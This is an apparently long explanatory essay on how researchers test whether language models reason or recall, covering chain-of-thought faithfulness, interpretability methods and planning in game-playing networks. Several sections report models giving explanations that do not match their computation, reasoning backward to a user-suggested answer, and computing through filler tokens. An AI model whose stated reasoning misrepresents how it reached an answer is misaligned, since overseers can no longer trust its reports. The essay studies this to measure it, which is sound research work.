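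Scores close to 100% show that a current model can discover the rules and goal of a game it hasn't seen, if it can keep its reasoning, but not how much it has practised on similar games. Some of the foundation's games are public, and a company could build many more in the same style. By December, this type of game may have been much more familiar to new models than to those that scored below 1% in March.

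Some systems also leave a record of what they inferred. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time. It saves confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files it can consult later. The agent scored 75.56 on a public competition leaderboard without internet access or any training on the test games. A tester can read its files to check whether it had found the real rule by the time it won, which the moves alone would not show.

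### Correct grids, unintended rules

A model can also solve a new puzzle by following a rule its designer did not intend. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for this in an older kind of puzzle, where a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Suppose the rule is to keep the tallest shape and delete the others. If the tallest shape happens to be red in every example, a solver might infer that the rule is to keep the red shape. It will still produce the correct answer whenever the tallest shape in the new grid is red.

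The researchers asked models for the rule as well as the finished grid, and compared their answers with people's. When the puzzles were presented as text, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people did. But the rules they stated were less often the intended ones, and many relied on surface features that happened to fit the examples. When the puzzles were presented as images, the models' grid accuracy dropped sharply, although they often stated the intended rule but failed to apply it. Counting only correct grids therefore overestimated how often the models found the intended rule from text and underestimated how often they found it from images.

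The evidence is imperfect, because a model might state one rule and use another, but it still shows why novelty isn't enough. An instance the model has never seen rules out verbatim recall of its solution, but the model may have practised on the same type of puzzle, or may be using a shortcut that works on most of the instances the tester is likely to draw. To expose a shortcut, the tester needs an instance on which the shortcut and the intended strategy give different answers. Bhatia's nearly finished board was such an instance, and it exposed the shortcut within a few moves, after 3,000 random boards had not.

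## Whether the model's own explanation shows its reasons

How much a model's words reveal about its reasons depends partly on whether it writes them before or after its moves. When choosing its moves, the model can draw on a chain of thought it has already written, but an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced them.

The order is easy to see in gpt-oss, two reasoning models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. According to the programmer Armin Ronacher, each model first writes a section labelled "analysis" and then one labelled "final". Both sections are ordinary text, and software separates them before showing the answer to the user.

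Users of most commercial models never see the original chain of thought. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep it private, according to Quanta Magazine. Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind OpenAI's unit distance proof, but the company had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with another model's help. Such a summary may explain the proof well but leave out how the model found it.

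### Explanations written after the moves

Suppose a model prints the seven moves that solve the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, and a tester asks why it moved disk 2 to peg B. The model answers that disk 3 couldn't move until the smaller disks were out of the way. That is a good reason, but the model could give the same answer no matter how it had produced the move. It could have recalled one of the many explanations online, or worked one out afterwards from its own list of moves.

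A tester could check whether a model's explanation describes how it chose its moves by showing it moves from an ordinary program, presenting them as the model's own, and asking it to explain them. If the explanation is as good as the one it gives for moves it did choose, it explains the puzzle, not how the model chose.

A good explanation is still evidence that the model has the method in some usable form, especially if the puzzle is an unfamiliar variant. But a model that has a method can still fail to carry it out, as Shojaee and colleagues found when they supplied the recursive method.

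Researchers at Anthropic found a clear mismatch between method and explanation in 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to recognisable things such as a number ending in 6, and estimated how each feature influenced the others. The model used two routes at the same time:

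1. One route estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" to get "about 92".
2. The other found the last digit, combining a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5.

Together, the two routes gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1. The researchers found no sign of this method in the model's calculation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, that it learned to add through a different process, and that nothing required the explanation to match the calculation.

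The researchers also changed the features to check that they affected the model's output. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume in a citation. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The method reveals only part of a model's computation, so the model might have carried the 1 in some way that the researchers missed. But if their account is right, the model computed its answer and then explained it falsely, so a false explanation is not evidence that a model memorised its answer. Similarly, a model might solve the puzzle with the cyclic rule but say that it used goal recursion.

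In experiments reported in the LessWrong forum post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, other models also seemed to be poor at describing their own methods. The models tested included the smaller gpt-oss, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, although one reader suspected that reasoning models would do much better.

### Reasoning written before the answer

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. A chain of thought can be unfaithful even though the model writes it before the answer. In an account of its research, Anthropic asks whether the written steps are the ones the model actually took or "a plausible argument for a foregone conclusion".

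Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning sometimes matches how it reached its answer and sometimes doesn't. In one problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the researchers found from its internal features that it had got this figure by dividing 4 by 5. When they changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model worked out the square root of 64, whatever answer the prompt suggested.

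A reader would have struggled to tell from the text alone which chain of thought was honest. Some false statements are easier to catch in puzzles, because a program can check each claim about the board. For example, models playing tic-tac-toe have described the board incorrectly in their reasoning and then made the best possible move.

### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested whether written reasoning has to be about the right problem. For *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small models from scratch to find a path through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Each training text contained a maze, a *trace* of the steps that a standard search program called A* took to solve it, and the path. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Because every line of a trace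 has an exact meaning, another program could check whether the traces a model wrote were valid.

The researchers then shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the trace for a different one. The path was still correct. On 1,000 new mazes, the models solved:

| Training texts | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, its own trace, path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Maze, another maze's trace, path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

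Each figure is for a model trained on the same kind of maze. A model trained on loop-free mazes and their paths, without traces, solved only 10.0%, so writing a trace helped a great deal, even when the trace was for another maze. The models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct path.

These results show that a model can benefit from writing text whose literal meaning is irrelevant, but not that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled a small share of the traces, and recovered only when they shuffled most of them. They conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. Another possible explanation is that a model trained mostly on correct traces learns to rely on them, so a few wrong ones do harm. This reliance might also explain the large gap on mazes with loops, because a model that uses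 its trace will do worse when the trace contains mistakes.

Models trained on the right traces also sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. This was rare on loop-free mazes, where 97.7% of the correct paths followed a valid trace. In a separate experiment with fewer training examples, that share was 87.9% for mazes of familiar difficulty and 51.8% for the hardest. However, the test was strict, because a single wrong step invalidated a trace that could run to thousands of tokens. A person can also make a mistake in their working and still get the right answer.

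Further training that rewarded only correct paths did not reliably improve the traces. On the mazes with loops, the model trained on the right traces went from solving 56.2% to solving 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 98%. Commercial reasoning models also learn partly from such rewards. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages faithful reasoning.

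The length of a trace wasn't a reliable sign of effort either. On familiar mazes, the models wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps, but on unfamiliar ones this relationship disappeared. The length of a chain of thought on a Hanoi puzzle may likewise be a poor measure of how much useful work the model has done.

### Dots in place of words

If irrelevant traces can help, meaningless symbols might too. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's chain of thought with varying numbers of dots, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought sampled for each question. An improvement would have suggested that the model was using the extra tokens for work that it didn't write down. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that early experiments of this kind on commercial models found no benefit.

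A year later, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small models could learn to use dots, but only if their training also included written reasoning for the same task, broken into parts that could be worked out in parallel. When the training examples instead used reasoning whose steps depended on the particular problem, dots gave no benefit on the longer problems.

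This makes sense because each extra dot gives the model another place to compute, but all dots look the same, so the printed text can't carry a result from one step to the next. In the Tower of Hanoi, dots might help a model that used the binary rule, because the model could work out each move separately. They would be less useful for goal recursion, where each subgoal depends on the one before.

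Newer models can benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* describes experiments by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts. In the paper's own experiments, accuracy generally rose with more filler up to a point, then levelled off and eventually fell.

Kambhampati thinks models mostly retrieve approximate answers, and he cites the weak link between a trace's meaning and its usefulness as support. The experiments with filler allow another explanation, that the model computes something it doesn't write down. Neither the filler experiments nor the shuffled traces can show which of these happens when a model produces a Hanoi solution.

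### Steps that make little difference

Researchers can also change one step of a real chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in one step of a model's reasoning about mathematics problems, stopped the chain of thought there and prompted the model for a final result. They then measured how much the change affected the model's confidence in the answer it had given after its full chain of thought.

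They did this twice for each step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The first version tests whether the model needs the step when it has everything before it. The second tests whether the step can lead to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|).

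As an invented example, suppose altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.93 in the first version and from 0.40 to 0.10 in the second. The effects are 0.02 and 0.30, so the step's score is their average, 0.16. Zhao and colleagues call a step *decorative* if it scores 0.005 or less.

On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the model wrote a correct check, but when the researchers altered the numbers before it, the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer.

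A low score doesn't always mean that the model didn't use a step. If a chain of thought contains the same result twice, the model may manage without either copy, but not without both. The researchers partly dealt with this by removing many steps at once. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones.

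The researchers also trained a smaller model on shortened chains of thought. They report that this cut the length of its reasoning by 66%, but their table shows a drop of only a third, from 732 tokens to 488. Its accuracy stayed at 88%.

### Changing the self-checks in a Hanoi solution

The most direct evidence on the Tower of Hanoi suggests that written reasoning matters. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) tested the two gpt-oss models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on a task adapted from the puzzle. Both got about 95% right when set to reason at length.

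The researchers identified six main patterns in the models' reasoning, including finding an analogy, searching systematically for a solution, and solving the problem strategically, as a person might. An analogy could lead a model to recall an algorithm. Searching is closer to working out the solution, since a model can search through positions without having memorised a method for that puzzle. But these labels describe what the text appears to do, and a model can write about searching without relying on the search to reach its answer.

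The researchers therefore tested part of the text by changing it, concentrating on the strategic passages, where the models often checked their own work. In some runs the researchers corrected a mistaken check, and in others they made a correct check wrong. For example, if a model wrote that disk 2 can move to C when disk 1 is already there, a researcher could change the sentence to say that the move is illegal, then let the model continue. The changes affected the accuracy of the final solutions, so the models were using the checks.

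The researchers also used causal mediation analysis to look for the parts of the model behind this behaviour. This method measures how much of an effect passes through a particular component, for example by copying the component's output from one run into another and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Each gpt-oss model contains many small sub-networks called *experts*, only a few of which process any given token. A small set of these experts had strong effects on self-checking, and combining their outputs could also make a model start checking.

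In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), Lee, Sun and colleagues had earlier traced self-checking in another small reasoning model to a few attention heads, the components that draw information from previous tokens. The model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target.

Other studies also find that the text has real effects:

- *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that changing the internal activity on reasoning tokens could change the answers of small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.
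- In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), models improved when they received part of a chain of thought, mainly because of its relevant content and not its length or style.
- Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied the flow of information inside models during multi-step arithmetic. As their title indicates, they concluded that the models computed their answers as they wrote.

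Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. A model may not need written steps to solve an easy problem, and many MATH problems are easy for recent models. Likewise, a model could recite the three-disk Hanoi solution from memory and ignore a false statement in its reasoning, yet depend on every written position to solve a scrambled eight-disk tower. Before editing a chain of thought, a tester should therefore check whether the model can solve the puzzle without one.

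### When an edit changes the process

When someone edits a model's chain of thought, the model may respond to the edit itself. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the smaller gpt-oss model and sums of two three-digit numbers. The standard chain of thought for 111 + 435 was 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

In the model's written working, 511 appears first as a result and then at the start of the next calculation. The researchers changed the second 511 to 611. A model that relied on the text would then write 641 instead of 541. Across 256 sums, the model followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time, so it seems to have mostly ignored what it had written.

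But when the researchers changed both copies to match, the model followed them every time. It had depended on the text all along, but the first edit had created a contradiction that led it to use other information.

The researchers then recorded the model's attention to earlier tokens in unedited sums and made it use those attention patterns on the edited sums. It now followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when they used patterns from other edited sums. The model had apparently reacted to the edit by drawing less on the altered number, so the edit had changed the process the researchers wanted to measure.

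They also let the model continue writing after an edit. A language model sorted the 3,072 continuations into four groups.

| What the model did after the error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Openly corrected it | 66.6% | wrote 112 + 100 = 812, then "Wait", and changed it to 212 |
| Added a step that led back to the right answer | 15.7% | turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325 |
| Carried the error through to the end | 11.7% | gave 827 for 252 + 175 |
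| Reached a wrong total, then gave the right answer anyway | 6.0% | calculated 601 for 148 + 753, then wrote 901 |

A common test of faithfulness counts how often the final answer stays the same after the model's written reasoning is edited. If the model openly corrects the edit, the test would treat the unchanged answer as evidence that the model ignores its reasoning, though the correction may mean that the model read the reasoning carefully. But someone who already knows that 252 + 175 is 427 could invent the subtraction of 325 to reach that answer, and the model may have done the same.

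Edits can also mislead in the other direction. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a model's internal activity switched on a pathway that the model didn't normally use. The change affected the output even though the altered part had played no role in the original answer.

These problems also apply to the Hanoi study, especially since it used the same small model. If the model resisted some of the edits, the study may have underestimated how much it normally relies on its checks. But correcting a mistaken check also gives the model information it didn't have. A better result therefore shows that the model can use a correct check, but not necessarily that it makes its own checks by carefully inspecting the board.

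### Text that affects the answer and text that describes it

A chain of thought can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning *tokens*, which carry information from one step of the computation to the next, from reasoning *text*, which is what a person understands by reading those tokens as English. The model may use the tokens in a way that has little to do with their English meaning.

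The shuffled maze traces are the best example, because writing them seems to help even though they describe the wrong maze. Conversely, a description could be accurate but have no effect on the moves, for example if a model worked out its Hanoi moves by goal recursion and described that method only afterwards.

To show faithfulness, an edit should therefore change the answer in the way the words imply. The score used by Zhao and colleagues measures only the size of an effect, so a high score doesn't show that the answer changed in that way. Kang and colleagues came closer to testing this by predicting the exact number the model should write after each edit.

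Their results also suggest using edits that don't introduce a mistake. This is possible in the Tower of Hanoi when a puzzle has two equally short solutions. For example, if disk 1 is on peg B and disk 2 is on peg A, the solver can swap them by moving either disk first. If the model writes that it will move disk 2 first, the tester can change the plan to say disk 1. The new plan is just as good, so the model has nothing to correct.

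If the model then moves disk 1 first, and rarely does so when the written plan is to move disk 2 first, the content of the plan controls the move. If it still moves disk 2 first, something other than the written plan probably determined the move. Even the first result would not show how the model came up with its original plan, because that happened before there was any text to edit.

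## Looking for the strategy inside the model

If a model computes a plan before it writes anything, a tester has no text to edit and must look inside the model instead. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which later layers use. Anyone who can run the model on their own computer can record all of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

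### What would count as evidence

Suppose a model is about to print the first move of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. If it uses goal recursion, its activations should represent the current position, the subgoal of moving the two smaller disks to peg B, and probably some later moves, such as disk 3 to C. Changing one of these representations should change the model's move in the way the strategy predicts.

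A representation of the position is the weakest evidence of a strategy. Once a disk has moved, its current peg is the last one printed next to its number, so a model could look up the peg without having any method for choosing a move.

Finding future moves in a model's activations can mislead too, because a model reciting a memorised solution may already represent move 4 when it prints move 1. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could probably predict its later tokens from its activations, but the model isn't planning.

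Hanna and Ameisen therefore count an internal representation of a later word as planning only if it causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. In the Tower of Hanoi, a representation of "disk 3 to C" would have to help cause the model to move disk 1 to C three moves earlier.

Finding subgoals inside the model would be most informative, because a model can reproduce a stored list of moves without them. It can also apply the cyclic rule without them, so a model that lacks subgoals could still be following a general method.

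### Three tools and one subgoal

Nobody seems to have published a search for Hanoi subgoals inside a language model. The gpt-oss study looked instead for the components behind self-checking. A hypothetical search for the subgoal "clear the largest disk" shows how the three main tools work.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a model's activations. Here, a researcher would run the model on puzzles with different start and goal pegs, record the activations just before the first move, and label each record with the peg where the smaller disks must go. A linear probe scores each peg with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the peg with the highest score. The researcher would train the probe on the labelled records, then test it on new puzzles.

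A linear probe can identify the correct subgoal even if the model has never computed it. When all the disks start on one peg, the smaller disks must go to the peg that is neither the start nor the goal. The start and goal pegs are both in the prompt, so the probe can find the third by giving those two low scores. The researcher can prevent this by adding puzzles in which disk 3 is already on its goal peg, where the smaller disks belong too. A probe that only adds a score for disk 3's current peg to a score for its goal peg cannot get all nine combinations of current and goal peg right.

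A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a set of activations *h* as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection:

*h* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a pattern, or feature, each *z* is its strength, and *b* is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero for any one token. The researcher then reads the texts in which a feature is active and tries to work out what the feature represents. One feature might be active from the start of a Hanoi solution until the largest disk moves. It could represent the subgoal of freeing that disk, but the disk moves halfway through the solution, so the feature could also represent "first half of the list".

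*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information. It is a *causal intervention*, in which the researcher changes the model's activations or written reasoning to see whether the output changes. To patch activations, the researcher runs the model on two puzzles, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. In the table, all the disks start on A.

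| Run | Smaller disks must go to | First move |
|---|---|---|
| Three disks, goal B | C | disk 1 to B |
| Four disks, goal C | B | disk 1 to B |
| Three disks, goal B, with the subgoal copied from the four-disk run | B | disk 1 to C |

Both ordinary runs begin by moving disk 1 to B. If the copied activations carry the subgoal and the model uses it, the altered run should begin by moving disk 1 to C. Neither puzzle calls for that move, so copying a finished decision from one run to the other can't alone have produced it.

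Some related experiments suggest that such a search could succeed. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a model that learned from records of goal-directed behaviour with no subgoals marked. The accuracy of linear probes for the subgoals rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. *H-Probes* (2026) reports that language models represent depth and distance in tree-shaped problems. Removing these representations had consistent effects on the tree tasks, although the researchers could not rule out every other explanation. The recursive Hanoi method is also tree-shaped, because each transfer of a tower includes two smaller transfers.

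### Small models that learned tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used all three tools on small language models that they had trained to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can calculate the best moves for every one. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for legal moves, the right format and correct answers. The table shows how often each model gave a best move.

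| Model | Before training | Trained on best moves | Trained on legal moves first, then best moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.0% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 8.0% | 10.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.4% | 34.6% | 42.1% |

The improvement from 8% to 76% is partly due to learning the rules. Before training, the largest model gave a legal move only 11.7% of the time. On boards with at least five legal moves, choosing a legal move at random would find a best move 39% of the time. The trained model found one 64% of the time, clearly better than chance. It also did almost as well on new positions (77.1%) as on its training positions (78.7%), so memorised answers don't explain its success.

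The score depended on how the prompt described the board. When the researchers replaced the description in words with a diagram made of characters, the best score fell from 75.6% to 50.3%.

Nagar and Tan then used probes to look for information about the game in the largest model's middle layer. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information | Before training | After training |
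|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strategic situation | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Whether two boards are rotations or reflections of each other | 0.70 | 0.70 |

"Strategic situation" covers categories such as a guaranteed win or a need to block. It includes forks (moves that create two threats at once) mainly where they guarantee a win. The probes could extract some strategic information, but training made it no easier to extract. A more flexible probe reached only 0.75 before training and 0.73 after.

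The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to see which properties separated the boards most clearly. On a two-dimensional map of the features, separation by turn became 17 times weaker during training, and separation by stage of the game became 8.5 times stronger. Separation by strategic situation and by symmetry remained weak. Nagar and Tan conclude that training mainly made the model rely more on information already in the prompt. But the increase for stage of the game may depend on the map. In the raw activations, the share of the main direction of variation linked to stage of the game stayed at about 20%, while the share linked to turn fell from 15% to 6%.

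Rotating or reflecting a board doesn't change the game, so a player who understands this should rotate or reflect their move to match. The largest model's moves matched on only 56.7% of pairs from its training positions and 57.7% of new pairs. The rate was still only 60% to 63% on pairs where each board had a single best move. A program that searched every continuation would match on all of those pairs without any concept of symmetry, so the mismatches mainly show that the model often misses the best move, which was already clear from its accuracy.

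The model sometimes misdescribed the board in its written reasoning even when its move was optimal. In one game, X held both ends of the middle row and could win by playing in the centre. The model chose the centre but wrote that this could win along a diagonal, even though O held one end of it.

In another example, the model wrote a plan for O "to force a win" and made a move that Nagar and Tan count as optimal. Only two squares were empty, and X could win on either, so O would lose on the next turn whichever one it chose. Both moves were equally good, so the choice is not evidence of planning.

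For activation patching, the researchers made 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. They ran the model on one board and, at the point where it gave its answer, replaced its activations with those from the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in 12 cases, and patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. This suggests that by layer 25 the activations contain whatever determines the move. Since only three layers remain, they could simply contain the move itself, so the result doesn't show how the model chose it.

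The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that the probes would also have missed any threat the model worked out while writing.

Nagar and Tan limit their claims to models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their results give a reason not to extend those claims to much larger models. In a tournament of full games, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model drew all 16 games against one commercial model but lost 84 games to stronger ones. The stronger models could do something in this game that the small model couldn't, and Nagar and Tan didn't examine what it was. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding correct answers can greatly improve a small model's play without making strategic information easier to find, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of a model a hundred times larger.

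### Looking ahead in chess

A much smaller network provides better evidence of a computed strategy. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the 109-million-parameter network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The full program also searches through possible moves, but the researchers tested only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass. The network treats each square as a token, so they could examine and change activations one square at a time.

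The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. If the network chooses the first move by looking ahead, it should represent the third move before making the first.

The researchers used activation patching by changing a detail of the board that affected which move was best, then copying the activations for one square from the changed board into a run on the original. Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of only 0.55.

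They also traced one route the information takes. A component in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. They set the number that controls this connection to zero and left the network's other numbers of this kind, about 1.5 million, unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%.

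A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network with random weights, so the 92% accuracy depended mostly on what the network had learned in training.

These results come close to meeting Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, because a representation of a later move influences an earlier move. They apply to difficult puzzles that the network solved, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position.

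Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network looks ahead to the fifth move, and weaker signs that it looks ahead to the seventh. The results varied with the type of puzzle. The component in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less otherwise. Cruz also tested puzzles with two promising lines of play. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, as we would expect if it were looking ahead along both.

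The network can also find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the move at an intermediate layer was correct but the final one was wrong. The network usually replaced a forcing move, such as a check or a capture, with a quieter one. Tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles to those on the puzzles the network solved, though some effects were smaller.

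The researchers suspected that the later layers favoured safe play too strongly. When they changed the activations to put less weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but no longer solved 129 that it had solved before.

A wrong move therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the strategy. The same could happen in a language model. It might compute that disk 1 should go to B in the four-disk Tower of Hanoi, but output the more familiar "disk 1 to C".

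Leela learned to predict the results of a search through future moves, so its training taught look-ahead much more directly than predicting web text does. Jenner and colleagues present their result as proof that a network can learn look-ahead, but say it doesn't support immediate conclusions about language models.

### One meaning for many names

Mystery Blocksworld raised the question whether a language model translates unfamiliar action names internally. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a translation in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They used 300 four-block problems and 15 sets of replacement names. The model solved 96% of the problems with the original names but only about a third with the best-known set of replacements.

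In one set, the names were random strings. The model explicitly identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the names, using about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for most other sets. The researchers think the training data probably included a version of the puzzle, so they left this set out of their analysis of the model's activations.

For the other sets, they recorded the activations each time the model mentioned an action, then subtracted the average for all the actions to leave what was distinctive about each one. If "attack" means "pick up" in one set and "illuminate" means it in another, the activations for the two words should become more alike as the model works out the rules. The similarity rose over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, then levelled off around the time the model moved from studying single actions to combining them into sequences. The activations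 also came to resemble those for the same actions in ordinary Blocksworld.

The model therefore seems to build a shared representation of each action, whatever the action is called. QwQ-32B's base model showed almost the same change when it read QwQ-32B's text, so this ability isn't specific to reasoning models. Kharlapenko and colleagues think the reasoning model's advantage is that it writes enough text to make use of the change.

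The researchers tested whether these representations help by taking them from late in successful attempts and mixing them into the early reasoning on 100 other problems. Representations averaged across all the sets of names worked best, and accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points for some sets. Random numbers also helped in the early layers, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings. From layer 20 onwards, the averaged representations helped more than random numbers.

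In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations for each action with that action's shared representation. The model did better than when they shuffled the representations among the actions, so it was using their content. But its accuracy was still reasonable when they gave every action the same representation, so it must have had other ways to tell the actions apart. When they subtracted the learned representations, accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points more than in a shuffled control.

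The study gives moderate evidence that QwQ-32B represents the actions abstractly and benefits from doing so. A solver needs abstract representations to apply a general method to unfamiliar words, but it could have them and still choose its moves badly. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't look for subgoals or planned moves. They expect similar findings in the Tower of Hanoi but haven't tested this.

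### Planning a word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked directly for planning in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so a model has to factor in the noun before it outputs the article.

The two smallest models always printed "a". Larger models did better on the "an" sentences, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right. The researchers used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of one part of a layer from its input. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model printed the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger made "an" more likely where the model had failed. Neither change had much effect on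 sentences that needed "a", the more common article.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had some of the same features, but fewer were active when they gave the wrong article. In another task, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but couldn't reliably use that answer to choose the verb before it, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

Rhyming couplets required planning over a longer distance. Given a first line, the largest model completed the couplet with a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, it ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead into it any better than the original words had, so the model met the first condition for planning but didn't clearly meet the second.

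Planning one word ahead is much simpler than solving a tall tower in a single pass. With ten disks, the first move has to prepare for moving the largest disk 511 moves later. A reasoning model can avoid some of this difficulty by writing down its subgoals, and following the cyclic rule avoids it entirely. Still, the results are a reason not to judge large models by small ones, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model showed almost none of the planning that the 14-billion-parameter model could do.

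### Local rules in Othello

A model can also have a general ability without using one general procedure. In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. One move can change the colour of many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly give the position.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a model that learned from lists of moves without seeing a board or the rules. It learned to continue games with legal moves, even, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, from sequences it had never seen. Probes could read the board position from its activations. In some situations, when the researchers altered this internal position, the model's predictions changed to match. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained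 seven language models on the game and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* presents evidence that, where a programmer would probably write one short procedure to update the board after each move, the model seems to use many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. The paper conjectures that the model has only these rules, but its evidence doesn't rule out a single compact algorithm as well.

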